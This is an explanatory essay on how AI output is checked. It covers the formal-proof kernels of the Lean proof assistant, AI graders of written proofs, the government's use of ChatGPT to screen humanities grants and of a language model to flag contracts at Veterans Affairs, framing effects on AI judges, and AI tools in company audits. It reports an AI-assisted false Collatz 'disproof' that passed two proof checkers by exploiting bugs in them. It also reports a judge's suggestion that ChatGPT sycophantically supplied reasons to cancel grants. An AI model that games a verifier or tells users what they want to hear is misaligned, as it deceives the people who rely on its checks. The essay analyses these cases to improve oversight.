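Even when the statement matches, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result from September 2026 does not correspond to the proof in prose. The result is that a solution to the equations that describe how fluids flow can "blow up", or stop being well behaved, under a suitable external force.

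If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, whatever route it takes. But it doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI may have avoided or repaired a mistake while translating the argument. A mathematician who wants to reuse a method from the written proof therefore has no guarantee that the method works.

Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every possible text perfectly, but a person can still compare one theorem in a paper with one theorem in Lean.

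### When the kernel itself is wrong

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" got past the kernel by exploiting a bug, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after receiving the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

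More worryingly, the false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker built to catch this kind of failure. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error the first had missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that the version of nanoda it passed was a week old. An up-to-date version would have rejected it.

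Both points seem fair. A second checker makes a false proof harder to construct, but AI models have become very good at finding bugs, and a model that finds a bug in one checker may also find one in the other. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the software that runs con-leche. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by con-leche's creator, reports that mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

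These bugs are not biases in the sense used for AI judges. The faulty kernel, for example, would have accepted the Collatz "disproof" no matter who submitted it.

### Language models that grade proofs in prose

More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code, so a person or a language model had to read the prose to check them. Written proofs skip steps, and the grader has to decide whether a phrase like "a similar argument shows" stands for a routine calculation or hides a fatal gap. The grader can miss an error in a flawed proof or raise a false alarm about a sound one. It also sees the author's name and confident tone, which may bias its judgment.

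In the AAAI conference's test, GPT-5 missed about a quarter of the correctness weaknesses planted in papers about AI, even when it worked in stages. That is only a rough guide to how many errors it would miss in proofs, because most of the papers' content wasn't proofs. Newer models, which can prove hard theorems themselves, probably miss fewer errors.

As with code, false alarms can outnumber correctly identified errors when most of the work is sound. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. If those 17 were the only flawed manuscripts, a grader that wrongly rejected 5% of the other 705 would raise about 35 false alarms, roughly twice the number of flawed manuscripts.

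A language model can translate a prose proof into Lean, which is more useful than grading it. Until recently this was too much work to be a routine alternative. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, according to Hales. Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean usually rejects a badly translated step, so nobody has to trust the model's opinion of the proof.

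Lean can check the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. A developer could ask a language model to compare the two, but the verdict would again depend on an AI judge, which could be biased by having just read the abstract's description of the theorem.

### Trusting the checker and reading the mathematics

Most readers who believe a Lean-checked result are still taking it on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts such results but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

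He has a point, since few people will ever run the code. But this authority is easier to test than a professor's. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with several programs written by different people, and any error would be visible to everyone.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole enterprise. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it, and that this social process makes a proof worth having. They consider 722 dense manuscripts at once a form of pollution, because they use up the attention that the process depends on.

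This argument seems too strong if it is about truth, since a reader of a formal proof who trusts the kernel has to study only the statement and its definitions. It is much harder to answer if it is about understanding. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, and a reader can't learn from Lean's check why a theorem is true or what else the idea behind it might prove.

Lean also does not measure a theorem's importance. It checks a proof of the theorem about rain and wind the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking, and there is no ground truth for importance to test it against.

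## Two US government reviews that relied on a prompt

When officials screen documents with a language model, the model may give a fair answer to a question they shouldn't have asked, much as Lean can perfectly check a proof of the wrong theorem. This happened in two reviews in 2025 by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created that January to cut spending. The prompts for both reviews later became public.

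### One question for 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museum exhibits and teaching. Outside experts normally assess each application, the agency's staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that had already passed through this process. Scholarly associations and authors sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the 7 May 2026 ruling by federal judge Colleen McMahon, gives the fullest account of the review that led to the cancellations.

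The review followed a presidential order to end federal programs for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The term usually covers efforts to include people whom institutions have historically shut out, but the order didn't define it, according to the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

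On 12 March two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders and soon took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had managed grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot". He then used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that the agency's staff had rated "not applicable".

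Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it.

A list of exhibits from ACLS (2026) includes one more instruction, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". At least two of the recorded answers contain those phrases, so either ChatGPT didn't always follow the instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt.

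The descriptions were short summaries from an NEH spreadsheet, though Cavanaugh considered them thorough. ChatGPT received no other information about each project. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox didn't read the applications or look at the projects' websites.

Fox pasted the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel. He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

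### A history of plastic and a whale skeleton

One of the grants paid for *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules, mostly between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes. Its explanation summarised the project, saying that the industry had influenced city officials, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and ended with "#DEI". ChatGPT cited no connection to diversity, equity or inclusion. Someone could perhaps invent one, for example by arguing that plastic waste harms poor neighbourhoods most, but ChatGPT didn't.

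Another grant would have helped a whaling museum design a pavilion around a full-size whale skeleton. "Inclusive" was one of several adjectives the description used for the visitor experience. ChatGPT answered yes because the museum wanted to "create an inclusive and impactful experience, which is aligned with DEI principles".

This mistake is different because the explanation does link the project to DEI, though only through the word "inclusive". Museums often use that word to mean that everyone will enjoy the visit. But Fox had asked whether the project related to DEI *at all*, so a literal-minded person might also have said yes because of that one adjective, even though the project was about a whale.

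### Why flagging nine in ten grants separates little

The court record contains several totals, which count different things:

| Number of grants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Biden-era grants on the list that Cavanaugh sent to McDonald on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked as DEI and terminated |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's cancellation lists |
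| About 40 | Biden-era grants that survived |

The ruling gives no separate count of the grants ChatGPT flagged. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 gives a rate of 91%, but the two figures may not cover the same grants. According to the ACLS exhibit list, Fox marked every grant the NEH staff had flagged as DEI, regardless of any ChatGPT answer, so the 1,057 may include grants that ChatGPT never screened. If it included 200 such grants, for example, ChatGPT would have flagged about 857 of the 1,162, or 74%.

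Even taken at face value, a 91% flag rate would make the test nearly useless for choosing among grants. Write *p* for the share of all the grants that really belong in the flagged group, under whatever definition the reviewer has in mind. Then:

share of flagged grants that belong there = (true positive rate × *p*) / flag rate

The true positive rate, which is the fraction of the group's grants that the test flags, can't exceed 1. With a flag rate of 0.91, the share of flagged grants that belong in the group is therefore at most *p* / 0.91, or about 1.1 times *p*, where *p* is the share of all grants that belong. If 30% of the grants belong in the group, at most 33% of the flagged ones do. A reviewer who picked grants from the flagged list would do barely better than one who picked from all the grants at random.

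In that example the test flags 91 of every 100 grants, 30 correctly and 61 by mistake. It correctly clears only 9 of the 70 grants that don't belong, or 13%. A higher *p* wouldn't make the test useful. If 90% of the grants related to DEI in some way, nearly all the flags could be correct, but the flagged list would include almost every grant.

The label also made little difference to which grants survived. About 420 grants without it were on the cancellation lists (1,477 minus 1,057) and about 40 survived, so a grant without the label still had roughly a nine-in-ten chance of being listed. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Fox and Cavanaugh first selected the DEI grants and then targeted the remaining Biden-era grants that didn't suit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT's answers may have served more as reasons for the cancellations than as a way to choose them.

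### Who decided, and what the court held

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for ending a grant where the rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them.

McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions. McMahon found that the documents contradicted him, and that he couldn't explain why some grants were kept while similar ones weren't. She concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions. She granted summary judgment, ruling without a trial because she saw no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

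The government argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in a different court, and that the terminations lawfully carried out the president's orders. It said it had no duty to subsidise every kind of speech and had legitimate interests in merit and in reducing waste. It also argued that any classification of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's, not its own.

McMahon rejected all of this. She held that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants, because Congress had given it none. She also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because they penalised grants for their perceived viewpoint or their association with the previous administration, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to terminate.

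On the last point, she compared two projects for veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, because it would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a reading program for veterans and other people in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans". The projects differ in other ways, so they aren't a strict counterfactual pair, but the explanations suggest that ethnicity made the difference.

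She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and treated its classifications as the government's own. Fox described the answers as an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

The court declared the terminations void and ordered the government to rescind the notices and inform the recipients. It didn't order immediate payment. McMahon sits on a trial court, so an appeals court can review the decision.

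### The "munchable" contracts

The second review covered contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined DOGE on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had written the first version of a program to flag contracts for cancellation as "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings that June.

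The program called a language model twice for each contract. The first call extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not. The main instruction was to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and another was to flag work the VA could do with its own staff.

Both calls used only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica reports that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for.

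The first call went badly wrong on money. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Together those values come to about $37 billion:

1,100 × $34 million = $37.4 billion

Sorting the results by contract value would have revealed a problem, because more than a thousand of the figures were identical. ProPublica traced some of the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers on the page. Public databases already contained the correct values, so using the model to extract them was unnecessary.

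The second call produced stranger results. The model flagged contracts for internet service. It correctly described one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", but a hospital can't work without internet service. It also flagged a core part of the VA's own purchasing system.

Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model marked every field it was supposed to extract as "not found", then assumed the contract was for administrative or related support and flagged it for lack of evidence of a clinical purpose. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices for patients and employees.

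The VA prompt also included an instruction about DEI, again without a definition, but the model flagged very few contracts for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract are unlikely to contain information about DEI. So an undefined term doesn't always lead to too many flags. The NEH descriptions were full of words like "culture" and "history" that ChatGPT could connect to DEI, while the opening pages of a maintenance contract rarely contain such words.

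Lavingia revised the prompt as he went. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia recalled that someone at DOGE had probably complained that the program wasn't "aggressive enough". Correcting only for missed contracts will tend to catch more of the contracts a reviewer wants to cancel, but also more that should stay.

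### What Lavingia said in his defence

Lavingia admitted the program made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He blamed a lack of time and the tools he had, and said VA staff later corrected the contract values. He had given the department a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and other people decided what to cancel. The VA said its employees, including contracting experts, reviewed each decision several times.

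This defence is partly convincing. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had cancelled. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all and wouldn't say which, so the true overlap may be larger. It may have cancelled flagged contracts for other reasons, but nobody outside the department can tell how often its staff rejected a flag.

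A human check also depends on how much time and information the person has. VA employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year they sometimes had only hours to defend contracts DOGE had picked out. One internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. This happened before Lavingia's program, so it doesn't prove that the later checks were equally hurried, but it is a reason to ask for more than an assurance that a human was involved.

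### The model's mistakes and the users' choices

Imagining a careful person with the same instructions and text helps separate the model's mistakes from its users' choices. If that person would have answered differently, the model made a mistake. If not, the fault lies in the instructions or in what the users left out.

| Case | What a careful person would have done | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|
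| History of plastics | Said no, or given an actual link to DEI | Model |
| Whaling museum | Hesitated over "at all" | Mostly the question |
| VA internet service | Flagged it, or objected to the instruction | Instruction |
| $34 million contracts | Read the right number, or left it blank | Model, on a task it didn't need to do |
| Ceiling lifts | Asked to see the rest of the contract | Missing text, then a bad guess by the model |

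A better model would probably correct the error about the plastics grant and many of the contract values. Current models can also read far more than 2,500 words, so the contract for ceiling lifts might be kept. But a better model that followed the VA instruction could still recommend cancelling the internet service, because that service does not directly support patient care.

Some of the grants that troubled McMahon most don't belong in this table, because Fox agreed with ChatGPT's answers. One was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. ChatGPT classified it as related to DEI because the film would amplify "marginalized voices". Fox said under oath that the grant was "inherently related to DEI". A more accurate model would not have saved it, because Fox was looking for grants like this one.

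McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them accordingly. That would be sycophancy, which is possible, but nobody tested for it. The words "relate at all" could have produced many of the same answers without sycophancy.

### How much wording matters in controlled tests

A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by how someone describes the question or the work. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested for it by asking AI judges the same thing in two opposite ways, such as whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. A judge that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

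The 3,300 items covered four tasks, in which the judges had to decide whether an answer was true, whether a reply gave usable help towards a forbidden goal (a successful "jailbreak"), whether a text was toxic and whether a sentence was grammatical. All 14 judges reasoned before answering and ran at temperature zero where that setting was available. The table gives the percentage of items on which some of them contradicted themselves.

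| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

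The largest models gave contradictory answers on about 6% to 8% of items. The smallest Llama did so on 66%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Larger models weren't always more consistent, though. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with only 6% for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

Hwang and colleagues didn't measure how often a harmless rewording would also have produced contradictions, so some of the ones they found may not be due to framing. Small models may also contradict themselves because they mishandle the word "not". Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only negation, which is a narrow kind of framing.

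A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, so it answers yes half the time. OpenAI's four models leaned slightly towards no, by about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and the Llama models leaned slightly towards yes. If these results carry over to grant descriptions, a general bias towards yes can't explain why ChatGPT flagged so many grants.

A better explanation is that Fox's question was extremely broad. Whether a project "relates at all" to DEI is a different question from whether it is mainly about DEI, so a good judge should answer the two differently, and doing so isn't bias. Framing effects can still decide close cases, but the question's breadth probably mattered more.

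Other research suggests that the effect of wording is hard to predict. *DeFrame* (2026) compares positive and negative framings on three tests of social bias and harmful answers. Models were more vulnerable to negative wording on one test and more sensitive to positive wording on another. In decisions about people, results tended to be more favourable to minority groups with positive wording, and this tendency weakened with negative wording. Larger models were generally less biased and their results differed less between framings, though not in every setting.

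A question can also suggest an answer. *FramingQA* (2026), a test set covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, includes questions that name either the right answer or a wrong one. The study distinguishes the effect of these questions from giving in to social pressure, since a model may accept a false assumption in the question and reason from it. The VA prompt contained an assumption of this kind. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that the prompt seemed to treat contracts as "almost inherently wasteful".

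The stated purpose of a review may matter too. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues kept 1,520 responses the same and told the judge what its verdicts would mean for the model under review. The judge's assessments changed systematically. Lavingia told the model in the prompt that it was looking for contracts to cancel, but Fox's question to ChatGPT didn't mention cancellation.

### The grant question, rewritten

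Here is one way to rewrite Fox's question. The definition is only an example, and a different office might choose another.

```
Decide whether this grant pays for a DEI activity.

A DEI activity is training, recruitment or selection that aims to raise the share of people from under-represented groups. Research, teaching or exhibits about a group of people do not count. Using words such as "inclusive" or "culture" does not by itself make something a DEI activity.

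First, copy the sentence from the application that says what the
money will pay for. Then explain how the definition applies to it.

Finish with one of these answers:
YES - the money will pay for a DEI activity
NO - the money will pay only for other things
CANNOT TELL - the text does not say enough
```

The definition replaces "relate at all" with a condition that a grant might not meet. The history of plastics doesn't meet it because it's a book about industry and city government. The whale pavilion doesn't meet it because "inclusive" is no longer enough by itself. The Chinese American and West Texas veterans projects now get the same answer because both consist of discussion and reading.

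Many of the spreadsheet descriptions were probably too short to show how a project would choose its participants. Fox's prompt required ChatGPT to answer yes or no anyway. The new prompt lets it answer CANNOT TELL, and someone then has to open the application. If that happened for a third of the 1,162 grants, people would have about 390 applications to read, which would be slow but feasible for an agency that had already reviewed all of them once.

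Asking the model to quote a sentence from the application lets a reviewer check its evidence. Ordinary code can search for the sentence and reject the answer if the model made it up, but it can't tell whether the sentence supports the verdict. ChatGPT's answer about the whaling museum relied on a word that was in the description, so a quotation without the definition would not have prevented that mistake. The model also has to give its evidence before its verdict, whereas Fox's prompt made ChatGPT answer yes or no first and then justify the answer.

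An office could also ask the model the reverse question, whether the grant pays only for things other than DEI activities, and have a person review any grant for which the two answers contradict each other. That would catch some of the unstable verdicts that Hwang and colleagues found, but not a mistake that the model makes under both wordings.

None of this would have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon held that the accuracy of the DEI labels didn't matter, because the government couldn't withdraw the grants for their perceived viewpoint and DOGE had no authority to withdraw them at all. But to write a definition, Fox and Cavanaugh would have had to state what they were looking for, and McDonald could have challenged that definition before the notices went out.

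## AI tools in the audit of company accounts

An auditor has to decide whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts, such as an investor. This question is better defined than "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" For example, a supermarket chain makes a material misstatement if it hides a loss by recording next year's sales as this year's, but not if it records the wrong price for one delivery of onions.

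Auditors promise reasonable assurance, not certainty, and they don't vouch for the company's future. Rather than check every payment, they work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and look for evidence there, for example by tracing a sample of recorded sales back to contracts, delivery notes and bank receipts.

AI can help with most of this work. Machine-learning software can scan every entry in a ledger for unusual patterns, while a person could test only a sample. Other tools match invoices to payments or read long documents. Deloitte's audit teams use AI to summarise board minutes and extract information from complex contracts, according to an unnamed source in an article on CAalley, a site for Indian accountants. Language models can also help write up the results. The accounting news site Going Concern reported that the US audit regulator asked mostly larger firms about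 generative AI, and some said staff could use it for first drafts of audit-related memos.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a ledger has a million entries, and 100 of them contain misstatements. A tool flags 90% of the misstated entries and only 1% of the sound ones. (In the terms used for AI judges, it has a true negative rate of 90% and a true positive rate of 99%.)

| Entries | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
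|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are correct is tiny:

90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the tool's alarms are false, even though it is right about 99% of the entries, because sound entries outnumber misstated ones by about 10,000 to 1. Wrongly flagging 1% of the sound entries produces about 100 false alarms for every misstated entry in the ledger.

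The tool is still useful. A random sample of 100 entries from the whole ledger has about a 1% chance of including at least one misstatement, compared with about 59% for a sample of 100 flagged entries.

Checking all 10,089 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a year. The firm could make the tool stricter, so that it flags only 0.1% of sound entries but also only 60% of misstated ones. That would cut the alarms to about 1,060, of which about 6% would be correct, but the tool would miss 40 misstatements instead of 10. Those misses may not matter much if they are all typing errors, but they would if one were a large fraud.

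These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to get because a firm can measure them only on a ledger whose misstatements it already knows. If an old ledger contains a fraud that nobody discovered, the firm will label the fraudulent entry as sound in its test data and count a tool's correct flag as a false alarm.

### How six firms approved their tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. Its *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) describes how the country's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) decided whether a tool was fit to use. The review covered software that helps auditors assess risks or gather evidence, whether or not it used AI. The FRC read the firms' policies, met each firm and looked at a small sample of tools. It examined the approval process and didn't measure the tools' accuracy. The firms'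 answers date from 2024, so their practices may have changed.

All six firms tested tools before releasing them for general use. Testing could include comparing a tool's output with the expected output or reviewing its code. Specialists in the firm's audit methods usually took part. Firms often tried a tool on a few audits first, sometimes of lower-risk companies.

However, some firms had no formal written policy for parts of the process. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, though others said they covered limitations in training. Some firms had never put certain older tools through formal approval. Some also exempted tools that only a few audit teams used, and left those teams to check them.

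Firms typically re-approved a tool only when someone changed it, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when a change required re-approval. One firm re-approved its tools at least every three years, even if they hadn't changed. That seems sensible for AI in particular, because a tool trained on past transactions can become less accurate when companies change how they do business.

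The firms were already using machine learning to analyse full sets of journal entries (the individual records in a ledger) and revenue transactions, but they used generative AI only for tools such as staff chatbots. They acknowledged that their approval processes might not cover the added risks of AI, such as biased output or results that nobody can explain, and were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make those changes as soon as possible because auditors were already using the tools.

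### Counting users instead of measuring quality

None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets.

Usage is a poor measure of a tool's quality. A tool that cleared every entry would miss every error, but it might still be very popular because it would save a lot of time. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop proper measures of quality, and the firms said they were looking to do so.

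Audit quality is hard to measure because most audits of sound accounts will reach the right conclusion even if the auditor does poor work. Regulators' inspections provide some evidence, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives figures for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC in the United States. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, and in 20% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. AI could have contributed to the fall, but so could better training or a different selection of audits, and we can't tell from these totals how much each contributed.

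A firm could learn more by having auditors use both the tool and the ordinary procedure on the same accounts and comparing the results. Some firms may already have the data for this comparison. The FRC has since noted that when a firm gives a new AI tool to a limited number of teams, those teams often carry out the ordinary procedure in full as well.

### Reading minutes and choosing contracts

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on language models and AI agents in audits. It was the first from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

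A tool can cause a bad audit even when its output is correct. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may overlook another obligation that belongs in the accounts. A firm can also go wrong by designing methods that give the tool's results too much weight as evidence. The FRC points out that AI can cover every item instead of a sample, but may provide less conclusive evidence about each one.

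How much human checking a tool needs depends on what the auditor does with its output. The FRC's guidance illustrates this with two hypothetical tools, one of which summarises board minutes. It divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings and combines the results, citing the passages it used. The auditor still has to read the minutes. The hypothetical firm in the guidance considered dropping that requirement, but wasn't confident that current models could consistently produce good enough summaries.

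The other tool selects sales contracts for an auditor to test. A language model extracts terms that may signal a problem with revenue, such as refunds and bonuses, and answers harder questions, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. Ordinary code then turns the warning signs into a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold and doesn't check the tool's classification of each contract.

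An AI tool that overlooks a clause can keep a contract out of the audit sample. If a refund clause adds 3 points to a contract's score, an unusually long term adds 2, and the auditor tests any contract that scores at least 5, a contract with both features should be tested. But if the tool overlooks the refund clause, the contract scores only 2 and the auditor may never open it. Testing the selected contracts will reveal false alarms, but it won't directly reveal the contracts that the tool missed.

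The FRC recommends testing the tool on many kinds of contract before release and telling auditors to watch for signs that it is missing things. It sets no minimum accuracy because the right level depends on the auditor's other checks. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a particular firm's tool is good enough.

Some of the safeguards the FRC suggests may also be weaker than they look. One is to have a second language model review the first one's work, since different models may have different biases. But models may also share biases, which is probably why a majority vote of 14 models did so little to catch bad feedback on students' code. The FRC also suggests showing the auditor the reasoning behind the output, but written reasons can leave out what swayed the verdict, as the experiments with author labels showed. Citations are more useful because the auditor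 can look up the passage, but they won't help the auditor find a clause the model left out.

### Guidance rather than new rules

Other audit bodies have mostly explained how existing rules apply to AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, has developed four guides on managing the quality of AI tools. The guides add no requirements, and the IAASB chose guidance partly because it can update it as the technology changes.

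In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed changes to three auditing standards, covering audit evidence, auditors' responses to risk, and analytical procedures (checks for figures that don't fit the expected pattern). The drafts clarify how the requirements apply when auditors use technology to obtain and evaluate evidence. The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December, so the final wording may differ.

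In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies. In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed five current projects to change its standards, none of them specifically about AI. The project on fraud may address technology, and a separate research project examines how technology affects audits. PCAOB staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and their auditors. The PCAOB doesn't define the term there, but seems to mean advanced AI in general.

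The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, not a regulator, issued its own practice aid on the same two uses in October. The institute warned that AI can distort evidence and auditors' judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

Inspectors may soon produce better evidence about what happens in practice. The FRC plans to review generative AI at the eight largest UK firms, according to DataSnipper, which sells audit software. DataSnipper adds that inspections have lagged behind the use of AI, partly because they look at audits about a year later. For now, the FRC says that monitoring a tool's effect on audit quality "may provide valuable information", but does not require it.

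### Believing management, or the machine

An auditor who finds an odd entry usually asks the company to explain it. The person who answers often knows much more than the auditor and may have a reason to mislead. Auditors therefore have a duty of professional scepticism, which means looking for evidence before accepting what managers tell them.

A language model auditing company accounts might trust a finance director's explanations too readily. False expert notes misled AI judges, and a finance director's explanation is also a confident claim from someone who ought to know. But those judges were reviewing the work of AI agents, not company accounts, so the results are a reason to test audit tools for authority bias but can't show how much of it they have.

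The FRC recommends testing tools for known biases in the underlying models. Neither its 2025 review nor its 2026 guidance gives results on whether tools accept management's explanations too easily, or treat a well-known company more leniently than an obscure one. A firm could test for both using pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, such as the same contract under a famous company's name and an unknown one's.

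Auditors can also trust the tool too much, which is called automation bias. The FRC repeatedly warns firms about this because language models tend to sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong. One remedy it suggests is for auditors to list the main risks themselves and compare their list with the tool's. This probably works better if they write their list before they see the tool's.

Auditors can also trust AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues ran an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate of a complex figure. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, in effect giving more weight to the company's estimate. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and auditors who now use language models every day may react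 differently.

Both mistakes could occur in the same audit. If a tool flags nothing, an auditor who trusts it too much may stop looking. If it raises 10,000 alarms and nearly all of the first few hundred are harmless, the auditor may start accepting any plausible explanation for the rest, including a false one for the entry that matters.

### Who pays for the audit and who chooses the tool

The company under audit pays the auditor, although the audit is supposed to protect investors and others who rely on the accounts. An auditor who challenges the company too much may lose it as a client. Auditors also have a reason to challenge it, since missing a fraud may lead to fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but those consequences are uncertain and may come years later.

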